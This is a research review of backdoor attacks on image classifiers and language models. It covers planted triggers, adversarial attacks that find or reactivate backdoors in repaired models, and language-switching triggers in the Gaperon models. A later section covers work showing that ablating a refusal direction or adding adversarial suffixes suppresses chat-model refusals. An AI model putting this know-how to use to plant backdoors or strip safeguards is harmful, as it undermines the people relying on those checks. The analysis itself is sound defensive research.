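In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data. They planted a backdoor in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and leaving the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the model more likely to classify it as a cat. Since cats in hats could easily occur in an untampered dataset, the pictures and labels alone don't prove that an attacker was involved.

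Some triggers arise without an attacker. In a model trained on unaltered ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a picture can change the model's answer to "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite a finding that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes models more likely to answer "deer". They conclude that no defence can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. For example, a defence may assume that triggers are small, or that triggered images form a separate group inside the network, but an attacker who knows the assumption can try to design a trigger that violates it.

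Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on unseen images with the feature, after training on exactly k examples that have it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

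s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A few pictures of a rare dog breed would help a model recognise that breed much more than the same number of extra pictures with grass would help it with anything. To measure the strength of a trigger, one experiment added a red square to 1% of CIFAR-10 images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, so that models that had seen different numbers of squares could be compared.

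One argument for assuming that the planted trigger is the strongest feature is that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a defence to target the planted one instead. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the feature that most easily controls the model. It doesn't help a defender who wants to know whether someone tampered with the data, because the strongest feature may occur there naturally.

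The argument is about what one can infer from a dataset, not how a trained network processes the feature. A network might represent a hat and a white square quite differently, even if both reliably make it predict the target class.

Given this argument, a useful comparison for the experiments on attack steps would be to add tennis balls to photographs, keep the images that a clean model then classifies as "tennis ball", and count the PGD steps needed to change that classification. If these images also took extra steps and often returned to their original class, neither effect would be specific to backdoors.

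### Backdoored language models

Recent studies of language models give some support to all three descriptions. In a language model, each token represents a word or part of a word, and each attention layer contains several heads that respond to different features of the text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model that can be trained to classify text. When a text contained the trigger, the heads attended much more to trigger tokens than to others. The difference was especially large in the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention, and it did not appear in clean models. This resembles the idea of a few dedicated neurons, though a head that attends to the trigger does not necessarily cause the wrong answer.

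*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. The triggers make the model switch to another language. The study used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see their effect. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the representation of the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Some of the attention heads that respond to the trigger also help represent French or German in ordinary text. The backdoor therefore partly reuses components that the model needs anyway, as one would expect if a trigger were an ordinary feature.

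*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced how a sequence of nine Latin tokens switches an 8-billion-parameter model's output from English to French. Several attention heads in the first 10 to 20% of layers process the tokens in order and combine them into a signal at the last position in the text. In the middle layers, this signal lies in a set of directions orthogonal to the direction that represents French in normal text. Simple classifiers trained to recognise the language from the activations still classify the language as English well into the later layers, although the model is about to write French.

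This is the clearest case of a trigger with a representation separate from the behaviour it causes. The shared heads are consistent with that separation, because one head can write in different directions depending on the text. But switching languages is a different task from misclassifying images, and the model was trained with these triggers from the start. The result therefore shows that such a separation is possible, but a white square in an image classifier may work differently.

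### Where the descriptions agree and where they conflict

A neuron is one axis of activation space, so a set of neurons and a direction can describe the same change in activations. If the trigger changes only ten neurons, its direction has ten non-zero entries, and pruning those neurons removes the change completely. If the change is spread evenly over 768 neurons, pruning half of them leaves about 71% of its length, while orthogonalisation removes all of it.

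The type of network affects which case is more likely. In a convolutional network, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that features in a transformer's residual stream don't have to line up with single entries. So pruning studies on ResNets and direction studies on transformers can both be correct for the networks they tested. Applying both edits to the same network would show how concentrated its backdoor is.

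A trigger that the network represents as a direction or a set of neurons could still be an ordinary feature. The network could represent antlers in either way too, and one could calculate both the direction and the set of neurons from pairs of images with and without antlers.

Researchers disagree on whether the trigger has a representation of its own, apart from the evidence it adds for the target class. The answer may depend on the layer. The Gaperon signal stays separate through the middle layers, while in the ResNets studied by Iwahana and colleagues, the trigger's effect just before the classifier closely resembles an efficient move into the target class. When PGD moves an image out of the target class, that move alone could therefore look like a reversal of the trigger direction in the last layers.

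## Attacks that start from clean images, and backdoors that survive repair

An attack that starts from a clean image has an extra way to cause a mistake on a backdoored model, because it can change the pixels so that the network responds as if the trigger were present. If attacks often do this without any information about the trigger, then small pixel changes can activate the network's response to the trigger, which makes it more plausible that they can also suppress it. Anyone with access to the model could then use the backdoor, and a repair tested only with the original trigger might leave the backdoor working.

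### Backdoors planted as traps

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, planted backdoors in their own models to detect adversarial attacks. They made one of these "trapdoors" for each class they wanted to protect and recorded the activations that its trigger caused, by default in the layer just before the softmax. When the model is in use, a filter compares each input's activations with this record and flags the input if the two are close.

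The idea is that an attack searching for a small change that leads into the protected class will find the planted shortcut before any natural weakness. Shan and colleagues report that the filter detected PGD and several other attacks with high accuracy. This accuracy suggests that the attacks used the trapdoor. Images with the same predicted class tend to have similar activations this close to the output, but a filter that reacted only to the predicted class would also flag ordinary pictures of the protected class.

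The attacks in this scenario target the protected class, so the result concerns the route an attack takes into a class, not how often an untargeted attack ends up there. Attackers could also avoid this route. Before publication, Shan and colleagues worked with an outside collaborator on attacks designed to get around trapdoors, and these weakened the defence.

### Adversarial examples that land in the target class

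Mu and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on clean CIFAR-10 images. On a clean model, the adversarial examples spread about evenly over the nine wrong classes, with about 11% going to each. On models backdoored with WaNet, more than 40% went to the backdoor's target class. They repeated this with each of the ten classes as the target, so the result can't be due to one class being easy for attacks to reach. They report the same tendency for patch, blended and reflection triggers.

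*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also found that adversarial examples tend to be classified as the target class, according to Karayalçin and colleagues. Three of its authors, including Niu, had worked on the earlier paper, so this is not an independent replication.

Mu and colleagues go further and infer that adversarial examples activate the same neurons as triggered images. Their evidence is that adversarial examples made on a backdoored model have features closer to those of triggered images than adversarial examples made on a clean model do. But many examples from the backdoored model are classified as the target class, as triggered images are, while most from the clean model are assigned to other classes. This could explain the difference in distance even if the attack had not affected the neurons that respond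 to the trigger. A more informative test would have been whether the adversarial examples were closer to triggered images of frogs than to real images of airplanes, the target class.

They also prove a result for a linear classifier whose trigger is a fixed pattern P added to the image. It gives a lower bound on the share of the perturbation r that lies along P. When the model classifies its training images with a very large margin, the bound approaches

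|r along P| / |r| ≥ (√2 − 1) / √((√2 − 1)² + 1) ≈ 0.38

In an image with 3,072 colour values, a random perturbation would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the trigger, so 0.38 is high. But about 85% of the perturbation's squared length still points in other directions, so "very similar" to the trigger is too strong a claim.

The bound also can't apply to PGD when the trigger is a small patch. If PGD changes all 3,072 values by the same amount and the trigger covers only 27 of them, the share along the trigger is at most √(27/3,072), or about 0.09. PGD might still activate the network's response to the patch, but only with a pattern that looks nothing like the patch.

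### A contrary result for WaNet

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports nearly the opposite for CIFAR-10. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks with BadNets, Blended, WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors, then ran 20 steps of untargeted PGD on clean images with a budget of 8/255. The backdoor's target class was among the least common predictions for the attacked images. For WaNet, it received only 1.03% of the images, about a tenth of an even share.

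They explain that untargeted PGD crosses the nearest decision boundary and that most images are not near the backdoor region. However, when they aimed PGD at the target class with the same budget, it succeeded on 99% of images in the WaNet model. The budget was therefore large enough to move almost every image into the target class, but untargeted PGD moved them into other classes.

The target was always class 0, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't report which classes a clean model predicts after untargeted attacks, so these attacks may rarely produce "airplane" whether or not the model has a backdoor. Mu and colleagues avoided this problem by using every class as the target in turn.

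### Clean images on vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues attacked 3,200 clean test images on each of their transformers, using five steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. They looked at which classes the images ended up in. At every layer, they also measured the cosine similarity between the trigger direction and the shift that the attack caused in the [CLS] token.

The table gives the number of images that reached the target class in models with 10% poisoning. The cosines are averages over the CIFAR-100 images that reached that class. A dash means there was no result.

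| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 images | Tiny ImageNet images | Cosine at layer 6 | Cosine at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 628 | 243 | – | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| TrojanNN | 571 | 22 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Blended | 623 | 7 | – | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| SSBA | 509 | 2 | 2,224 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| WaNet | 1,203 | 128 | 146 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| BPP | 656 | 1,327 | – | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Input-Aware | – | 0 | – | – | – |
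| Even share over all classes | 320 | 32 | 16 | | |

On CIFAR-100, 41% of the images attacked on the BPP model reached the target class, compared with 0.2% on the Blended model. On the WaNet and BPP models, images that reached the target class had moved strongly along the trigger direction by layer 6, halfway through the network. For images that ended up in other classes, the average cosine with the trigger direction was only −0.13 on WaNet and 0.23 on BPP. For these two backdoors, the attack seems to have found the trigger's internal representation even though it started from clean images.

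Another possible explanation is that the trigger direction overlaps with the target-class direction even at layer 6, since the early layers of WaNet and BPP models can affect the target class's score almost directly. Any image moving towards the target class would then appear to use the trigger. Measuring the same cosine for real images of the target class would help to settle this.

For BadNets, images that reached the target class were no better aligned at layer 6 than those that did not. This result is weak evidence by itself, because information about a patch reaches the [CLS] token later than information about a stealthy trigger. The later layers are a fairer test, but even at layer 11 the average cosine was only 0.29. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of that alignment to the images being classified as the target class. The BadNets target class received over seven times as many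 images as an even split would give it, but some other classes received about as many.

On CIFAR-10, the target class received more than an even share under all six backdoors. Four of the backdoors had similar counts despite very different triggers, and their images showed little sign of alignment in the middle layers. Attacks on a clean transformer might favour that class too. WaNet had by far the highest count, but its average cosine at layer 7 was only 0.21. The standard deviation was 0.49, so some of these images must have followed the trigger direction closely while others moved against it.

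### Why the results conflict

Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the preference for the target class is largely confined to datasets with few classes. With only ten classes, a small bias is enough to send many images to one of them. But this doesn't explain why attacks on CIFAR-10 tended not to move images to the target class in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, or why 2,224 of 3,200 images ended up in the target class for SSBA on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

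They also propose that PGD can exploit stealthy triggers more easily than visible ones. WaNet and BPP change an image only slightly, so PGD may be able to produce a similar effect while changing each colour value by at most eight levels. It can't draw a white square within that limit. The CIFAR-100 results mostly fit this explanation, but SSBA is also invisible and attracted only two images there.

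SSBA's results on Tiny ImageNet are even harder to explain by the trigger's visibility. When the poisoning rate was 5% instead of 10%, the number of images reaching the target class fell from 2,224 to 123, and the average cosine at layer 6 fell from 0.81 to 0.30. The trigger was the same and worked almost equally well, with an ASR of 98.9% at the lower rate and 99.3% at the higher one. Two backdoors with the same trigger and nearly the same ASR can thus differ greatly in how easily an attack finds them. Testing whether the extra poison or chance variation between training runs caused the difference would require several models at each rate.

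Differences in training may explain the sharpest disagreement, between the WaNet results of over 40% and about 1%. The type of network can't explain it, because both results come from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them for at most 20 epochs. Its WaNet trigger worked on only 60% of images, so the network may have learned the warp too weakly for an attack to find it. The paper also describes its training as standard, which suggests that it left out the correctly labeled images with altered warps that WaNet's usual procedure adds.

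A weak backdoor can't be the whole explanation, since their BadNets trigger worked on 97% of images and untargeted attacks avoided its target class too. The length of the attack may also matter, because an untargeted attack that keeps running after the image first changes class can push it through that class into another. Attacks of 5 and 20 steps might therefore end in different classes on the same model. Recording the class at the first change as well as at the end would show how often this happens.

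### Triggers made by hand from adversarial examples

An alternative trigger is a pattern that differs from the trained trigger but is claimed to activate the same backdoor. *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) showed how to make one with access to the model but not to the trained trigger or the training data.

Adversarial examples of ordinary networks usually look like noise, so Sun and colleagues attacked a smoothed version of the classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a denoising network and takes the most common answer. When the original classifier had a backdoor, attacking the smoothed version with large, untargeted changes to an image produced visible blotches of colour. A person then cropped a blotch, or made a plain square in one of its colours, and pasted the result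 onto other images.

On six ImageNet classifiers with two or five classes, the handmade triggers worked better than the original ones. In a five-class BadNets model, for example, the new trigger had an ASR of 89.2%, compared with 72.6% for the original. This comparison somewhat favors the new trigger, because Sun and colleagues made several for that model and 89.2% is the result for the best one. Random crops from the same adversarial images had an ASR of only 11%.

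They also tested whether such patches would fool any classifier, backdoored or not. In a user study, people with basic knowledge of machine learning made patches for classifiers from TrojAI, a benchmark that mixes clean and backdoored models. The patches succeeded on 97% of images in backdoored classifiers and 6% in clean ones. Other participants worked from adversarial examples of the original classifier, without smoothing, and their patches succeeded on 80% and 5%. Both results are good evidence that an attack on clean images can reveal a backdoor, because patches that exploited ordinary weaknesses should have worked on clean models too.

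The limit on the perturbation helps explain why patches appear here but not in the PGD experiments. Those experiments allowed each colour value to change by only eight levels out of 255, which is too little to paint a patch. Sun and colleagues limited the total length of the perturbation instead of the change at each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their smaller budget of 20 is enough to change every colour value in a 30-by-30 patch by about 0.38, or 98 levels.

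It is less clear how much the new triggers differ from the old ones. In most cases, the blotches shared colours with the original trigger, so many of the handmade patches may be rough copies of it. A model with a black-and-white trigger gives better evidence that they can differ. The patches that worked on it were noisy and looked quite different from the original, yet their ASR was 83.0% and 88.6%, compared with 75.8% for the original.

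In most of the ImageNet experiments, Sun and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an existing network. The earlier layers were not trained on the trigger, so the last layer could only link existing features to the target class. Any patch with similar features should therefore also activate the backdoor. A network trained from the start on poisoned data could develop a more specific response to the trigger, although the TrojAI results suggest that alternative triggers are not limited to models with a retrained last layer.

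### Adding the trigger direction to the attack

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* takes a different approach, called the Feature-Guided Attack (FGA). Instead of making one patch for many images, it computes a separate perturbation for each image by maximising

J(x) = −CE(f(x), t) + β ⟨φ(x), d⟩

The first term is the usual objective of a targeted attack, where CE is the cross-entropy loss, f(x) is the model's output and t is the target class. In the second term, φ(x) is the image's features just before the final layer, and d is the trigger direction in that feature space, scaled to length 1. This term favors changes to the image that move its features along d, and β sets how strongly. Computing d requires the original trigger, so FGA is a research tool, and an outsider could not run it on someone else's model.

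With 200 steps and a budget of 32/255, FGA made a ResNet-18 classify 92 to 100% of CIFAR-10 images as the target class. The researchers argue that the second term ensures that the perturbations use the backdoor, whereas ordinary targeted PGD might reach the target class through an unrelated weakness.

Their results give little support for this distinction. At the same budget, targeted PGD without the second term matched or beat FGA in all twelve combinations of dataset and backdoor they tested on a ResNet-18. FGA's perturbations aligned more closely with d, but FGA is designed to maximise that alignment, so this doesn't show that the backdoor caused the change of class.

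The extra term probably adds so little because, at this layer, the trigger direction is almost the same as the target-class direction. When the researchers multiplied d by the final layer's weights, the target class got a large score and the other classes got small ones. They also added increasing amounts of d to the features of 100 clean images in a BadNets model, and the average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the added amount reached 60% of the trigger's usual shift. This confirms that d controls the model's answer, but any direction that strongly raises the target class's score would have the same effect.

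The paper's definition of the backdoor region has the same problem. The researchers first define the region as a part of the feature space that the model assigns to the target class, and later as everything the model assigns to that class. By the later definition, every successful targeted attack enters the backdoor region, and so does every correctly classified picture of an airplane. Clean models would also have such a region, though the researchers say clean models don't.

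Their theoretical argument for alternative triggers has a similar gap. They point out that a network compresses its input, so many pixel patterns must produce the same shift in its features. This is also true of any feature a clean network has learned. It makes alternative triggers likely, but it can't show that a particular perturbation is one.

### Attacks on repaired models

The researchers then attacked models repaired with either BAN or Neural Attention Distillation (NAD). BAN, whose detector was described earlier, also repairs a model by fine-tuning it while disturbing its neurons. NAD fine-tunes the model so that its attention maps match those of a clean teacher network. All results in the table are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

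| Backdoor | FGA before repair | Original trigger after BAN | FGA after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | FGA after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended | 99.5% | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 100% | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 92.4% | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A clean ten-class model would give an ASR of about 10%, so both methods almost completely disabled the original triggers, except the Input-Aware trigger after BAN. FGA still succeeded on most images. The paper concludes that repair removes the trigger's effect but leaves the backdoor in place.

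Similarly, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), cited by Karayalçin and colleagues, found in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* that adversarial examples can reactivate the backdoor in repaired models. But this claim requires evidence that the backdoor itself is active again, since an attack could produce the target class without it.

In another experiment, the FGA researchers made adversarial examples with FGA, labeled them correctly and fine-tuned the backdoored model on them for five epochs. On CIFAR-10, the same perturbations still worked on 96 to 99% of images for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. The researchers take this as a sign that the backdoor occupies a broad region, so closing one path leaves others open. But brief fine-tuning on a fixed set of adversarial examples might also fail to protect a clean model.

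They treat Input-Aware as a partial exception because its success rate was only 17.8% after this fine-tuning. That may be only a small drop, since targeted PGD had reached just 22.3% on the original Input-Aware model at the same budget of 8/255.

### The missing test on clean models

The paper does not report running FGA or targeted PGD on a model that never had a backdoor. The researchers had already trained such models and tested the original triggers on them, so this comparison would have needed little extra work. The comparison matters because ordinary networks are also easy to attack, even with a budget of 8/255. Making a model predict a chosen class is harder than making it predict any wrong class, but FGA's main results use four times that budget.

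Targeted PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reached the target class on 97 to 99% of images in the BadNets, Blended and WaNet models, but on only 22% in the Input-Aware model. The published results fit two explanations, depending on how often the attack would succeed on a clean model. If a clean model gave about 22%, the other three backdoors would have made their target class much easier to reach. If it gave about 98%, those backdoors would have made no difference, and Input-Aware training would have made the class harder to reach.

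The researchers also don't make clear which budget they used on the repaired models. The main text gives 32/255 for FGA, the appendix gives 8/255 as the default, and the repair results are reported without a budget. The Input-Aware figures suggest the larger one, because an attack that reached 85% success after NAD at 8/255 would have been far more successful than targeted PGD was before any repair.

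If the budget was 32/255, repair made the attack less effective in every case, by 7 to 36 percentage points. The remaining success could come from a surviving backdoor or from the ordinary weakness of an undefended network. After repair with BAN, FGA succeeded 74 to 87% of the time. A 20% success rate on models that had never been poisoned would be strong evidence that part of the backdoor survived, while a rate of 80% would mean that the repaired models were about as vulnerable as clean ones.

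## Experiments that would show whether an attack removes the trigger representation

A model's output after an attack doesn't show whether the attack removed the trigger representation. When Karayalçin and colleagues ran 15 steps of PGD from triggered images, the shift in the [CLS] token pointed against the trigger direction in the later layers, often with a cosine below −0.5. They conclude that the extra steps reverse the backdoor's internal feature. But any attack that moves an image out of the target class must lower that class's score relative to another class, and near the output the trigger direction overlaps with the target-class direction. The shift could therefore point against the trigger direction even if the attack didn't reverse the backdoor's feature. The cosine also doesn't measure the size of the shift, so the attack may have undone only a small part of the trigger's effect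 on the token.

### Erased, unread or outvoted

Suppose a white square adds 8 points to the "airplane" logit of a frog picture. The model gives 12 for airplane and 5 for frog, and without the square it would give 4 and 5. A successful attack brings the answer back to "frog". The trigger's representation could then be in any of three states:

- Erased: the activations no longer reflect the square in any way, and "airplane" has lost its 8 points.
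- Present but unread: the activations still reflect the square, but the later layers no longer turn this into points for "airplane".
- Outvoted: the square still adds its 8 points, but the attack has raised "frog" above 12.

A defender who inspects activations could still catch an attacked image if later layers don't use the trigger representation or other features outweigh it, but not if the attack removes the representation.

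An attack can also combine these effects, so whether the trigger representation is missing can depend on which part of the network is measured. In a vision transformer, the corner patch's token might still represent the square after attention has stopped carrying that information to [CLS], which would leave the trigger represented in the patch token but not in [CLS].

### A precedent from language models

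Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) computed a "refusal direction" in 13 open chat models, which is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Karayalçin and colleagues took their method from this work.

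Arditi and colleagues also studied an adversarial suffix, which is text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Like PGD on a triggered image, the suffix changes the input so that a trained response disappears. They ran a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, on 128 harmful instructions, each unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction in the unchanged and random-suffix versions. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to about the level seen with harmless instructions.

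Arditi and colleagues then looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. The adversarial suffix shifted these heads' attention from the instruction to the suffix, and they contributed less to the refusal direction. So refusal had nearly vanished from the last token, but the instruction's tokens may still have represented its harmful content. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work by Zou and others that found suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could hold if the model still represented harmfulness but these heads did not use that information.

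The suffix analysis covered one suffix on one model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later examined two models, using suffixes from an existing collection because a standard search method failed on both. It found that a few suffix tokens produced much of the effect, and that they affected refusal features in much the same way as suppressing the model's harmfulness features. The more a token suppressed refusal, the less additional effect suppressing the harmfulness features had, which suggests that the two work partly through the same mechanism.

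Before measuring any cosines, a second follow-up, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), checked that adding and removing the refusal direction changed the behaviour of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B as expected. The random suffix and this check can also be used with backdoored image classifiers.

### Choosing models and images

The protocol below is a proposal, and nobody appears to have run it as a whole. Trigger directions, activation patching, probes and the idea of adding an activation term to PGD come from published work. The matched step counts, the corrected trigger component, the comparison images and the decision table are new.

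BackdoorBench's public ViT-B-16 models are a good starting point because the trigger directions in them are known to work. The CIFAR-10 models are the best choice because the matching below needs many images of the target class, and the CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, compared with 100 for CIFAR-100. BadNets and WaNet would provide one visible patch trigger and one subtle warping trigger. The experimenter also needs a clean ViT-B-16, fine-tuned in the same way on unpoisoned data.

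Some models can no longer recognize the target class after the trigger direction is removed, and these should be left for later. The test images should be split into three sets, one to compute directions, one to train probes and one for the final measurements. If a direction were computed and tested on the same images, it would partly fit the quirks of those images.

### Fair step counts

The protocol starts with two controls missing from the experiment by Yin and colleagues. The first runs PGD on the same triggered images in the clean model. The second pairs each triggered image with a clean target-class image that has nearly the same logit margin.

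The two images in each pair should also match in slope. Margin and slope together predict the number of steps, so both images should take the same number unless something changes along the path. Some triggered images may have larger margins than any clean airplane image, so the experimenter should report how many could not be matched.

Experiments should report the smallest perturbation that works alongside step counts, because PGD can take many steps rearranging a perturbation after it reaches the maximum size allowed by the budget. Binary search can estimate this smallest size. If a budget of 8/255 succeeds, the next test uses 4/255, followed by 2/255 if that succeeds or 6/255 if it fails. Five tests after the one at 8/255 narrow the estimate to within a quarter of a brightness level. The step size has to shrink with the budget, and the result is only an upper limit, since PGD may miss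 a smaller perturbation that would also work.

The results should separately report the images that never change class. Suppose 60 of 100 triggered images change class after an average of six steps and the other 40 never do, while all 100 clean images change after an average of five. Averaging only the successes would hide the 40 triggered images that never changed. A curve showing the share of images still unchanged after each step would include them.

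These counts show how much of the gap could still be due to the trigger's internal representation, but they can't show whether the attack erased the trigger.

### Following the trigger through the attack

The next measurement follows the trigger's representation step by step, after removing its overlap with the target class. Let r be the trigger direction at some layer, at its full length. Let c be the target-class direction, computed as the average activation on clean target-class images minus the average on other clean images, and scaled to length 1. The corrected direction is

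r⊥ = r − (r · c) c

and the share of the trigger's shift that an attacked image retains is

q = r⊥ · (h_attacked − h_clean) / |r⊥|²

Here h_attacked is the activation of the attacked image, and h_clean is the activation of the same image without the trigger or the perturbation. An average triggered image has q = 1 before the attack. A value of 0 means none of the trigger's shift along r⊥ remains, and a negative value means the attack pushed the activation past its clean value in that direction.

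The closer r is to c, the less of the trigger direction remains after the correction. At a cosine of 0.9, r⊥ keeps 44% of the trigger direction's length, but at 0.99 it keeps only 14%, which may be too little to distinguish from noise. This will often happen near the output, where the two directions can nearly coincide, so the middle layers are more promising. If almost nothing remains at a layer, the trigger has no average shift of its own there, and q can't distinguish erasing the trigger from leaving the class.

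One should record q and the logit margin after every step, at every layer, for [CLS] and for the patch tokens. If q falls while the margin hardly changes, and the margin then collapses, the attack had to weaken the trigger's representation before it could sharply reduce the margin. If the margin falls steadily while q stays near 1, the attack did not have to weaken that representation. Transformers also rescale each token's vector before a layer processes it, so an increase in the vector's length can dilute a trigger component that has not changed. Recording that length will reveal this.

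Several controls are needed:

- Random directions of the same length show how much any direction changes during an attack.
- The directions of other classes, corrected in the same way, show whether r⊥ behaves differently from an ordinary class direction.
- Random perturbations of the same size play the part of Arditi and colleagues' random suffix.
- Adding the attack's perturbation to the untriggered copy of the picture shows how q fell.

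As an example of the last control, suppose the attack lowers q from 1 to 0.2 on the triggered image. If the same perturbation takes the untriggered copy from 0 to −0.8, the attack works by pushing q down, as it would on any image. If the untriggered copy stays at 0, the attack interferes with the network's response to the square. Both remove the component, but only interference would support the idea that the attack switches off neurons that detect the trigger.

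### Changing the component and watching the answer

A fall in q might accompany the change of class without causing it, so the next step is to change q directly. The first test is to remove r⊥ from ordinary triggered images at the chosen layer. If most of the images stay in the target class, the model doesn't depend on r⊥ at that layer, and the layer can't be used for the rest of the protocol.

Adding (1 − q) r⊥ to an attacked image's activations sets q back to 1, which restores the trigger component. If the attack worked by erasing that component, the target class should return. The attack must continue for a few steps after the class changes, until the new class leads by a margin typical of clean images, because an image that has just crossed a decision boundary can cross back after almost any small change. Adding random vectors of the same length will show whether the image is far enough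 from the boundary.

Restoring the trigger representation provides little information when q is still close to 1. Subtracting q r⊥ from the attacked image then distinguishes the two remaining outcomes. If the trigger still supported "airplane" but was outvoted, removing it increases the lead of "frog". If the trigger was unread, the lead hardly changes.

Another test is to weaken the trigger before the attack and see whether the extra steps disappear. One can reduce the trigger component to 75%, 50% and 25% of its strength, keeping only images that the model still classifies as "airplane". Removing it completely would spoil the comparison, because the frog would no longer start in that class. The reduction has to stay in place while PGD runs. Because a weaker trigger will also have a smaller margin, the test should check whether the step count falls by more than expected from the margin and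 slope.

Finally, one can run the attack while holding the component in place. The feature-guided attack in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* adds a term that pushes activations along the trigger direction. A different term would keep them where they started:

J(x) = CE(f(x), t) − λ (q(x) − 1)²

PGD maximises J. The cross-entropy term pushes the image out of the target class t, and the second term penalises any change in q, with strength λ. The penalty should cover several layers at once, because otherwise the attack could leave the component intact at layer 6 and erase it at layer 8.

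If this attack succeeds as often as ordinary PGD with the same budget, an attack doesn't need to erase the component, although ordinary PGD may still erase it. If it fails, PGD may only have failed to optimize the harder objective, so the experimenter should repeat the attack with more steps and with random directions held fixed. An advantage of this test is that it produces an actual image, which the network processes normally, with no edits to its activations.

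### Right answers by the wrong route

Restoring a component is a form of activation patching, and it can produce the expected answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how with a tiny network that turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x). The network outputs twice the second activation plus the third, which is always x. The first activation isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero.

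The run with x = 1 has activations (1, 0, 1). Replacing its third activation with the one from the run with x = 5 gives an output of 5, as it should. But patching from the same run along the direction halfway between the first two activations gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference between the inputs came from the first activation, which is not connected to the output, and the patch transferred it to the second, which is normally zero.

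Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model, in a task where it has to choose between two names. In one MLP layer, patching a single direction reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7% on average. The reduction was only 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that does not affect later layers, and patching the whole layer did not reduce the lead at all. The corresponding correction made much less difference for a direction in the residual stream, where the reduction was 140.7% before it and 127.5% after. (Above 100%, the wrong name takes the lead.) Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching in the residual stream, because everything that passes between layers at a given token goes through it. In a vision transformer, one would have to patch all the tokens, since information about the trigger could otherwise return to [CLS] from an image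 patch.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check can reject a sound direction. In the tiny network, the third activation does carry the signal, yet keeping only the part of its direction that affects the output lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. They add that rescaling this part to length 1 would make the drop even larger, but the calculation gives an output of 5. The misleading direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, and is best treated as one piece of evidence among several.

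Restoring a component may also combine it with activations that would never naturally accompany it. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common interventions, including patching along an average difference, move activations outside their natural distribution. The shift is harmless where it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate hidden pathways.

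Checking how far edited activations lie from natural ones does not always reveal whether an intervention succeeded through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions depended on them. In one of two tasks, commonly used distance measures did worse than guessing at identifying successful interventions that had used a planted pathway (AUC 0.21 to 0.46).

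Their own test forces each later neuron to stay within the range it shows on natural inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when the pathway pushed single neurons out of range (AUC 0.82 to 1.00), but was unreliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. The restoring experiment could include a similar check by limiting the later neurons to their ranges on ordinary triggered images. If "airplane" then no longer returned, the result would be suspect.

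The danger may be modest here because the trigger direction is a plain average rather than the result of a search. Liu and Chen found that a method that searches for an effective direction tends to find hidden pathways. On the task where the distance measures failed, 81 to 100% of that method's successes relied mainly on planted pathways that push single neurons out of range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range, though the figure was about 30% for one kind of search in Qwen2.5-7B.

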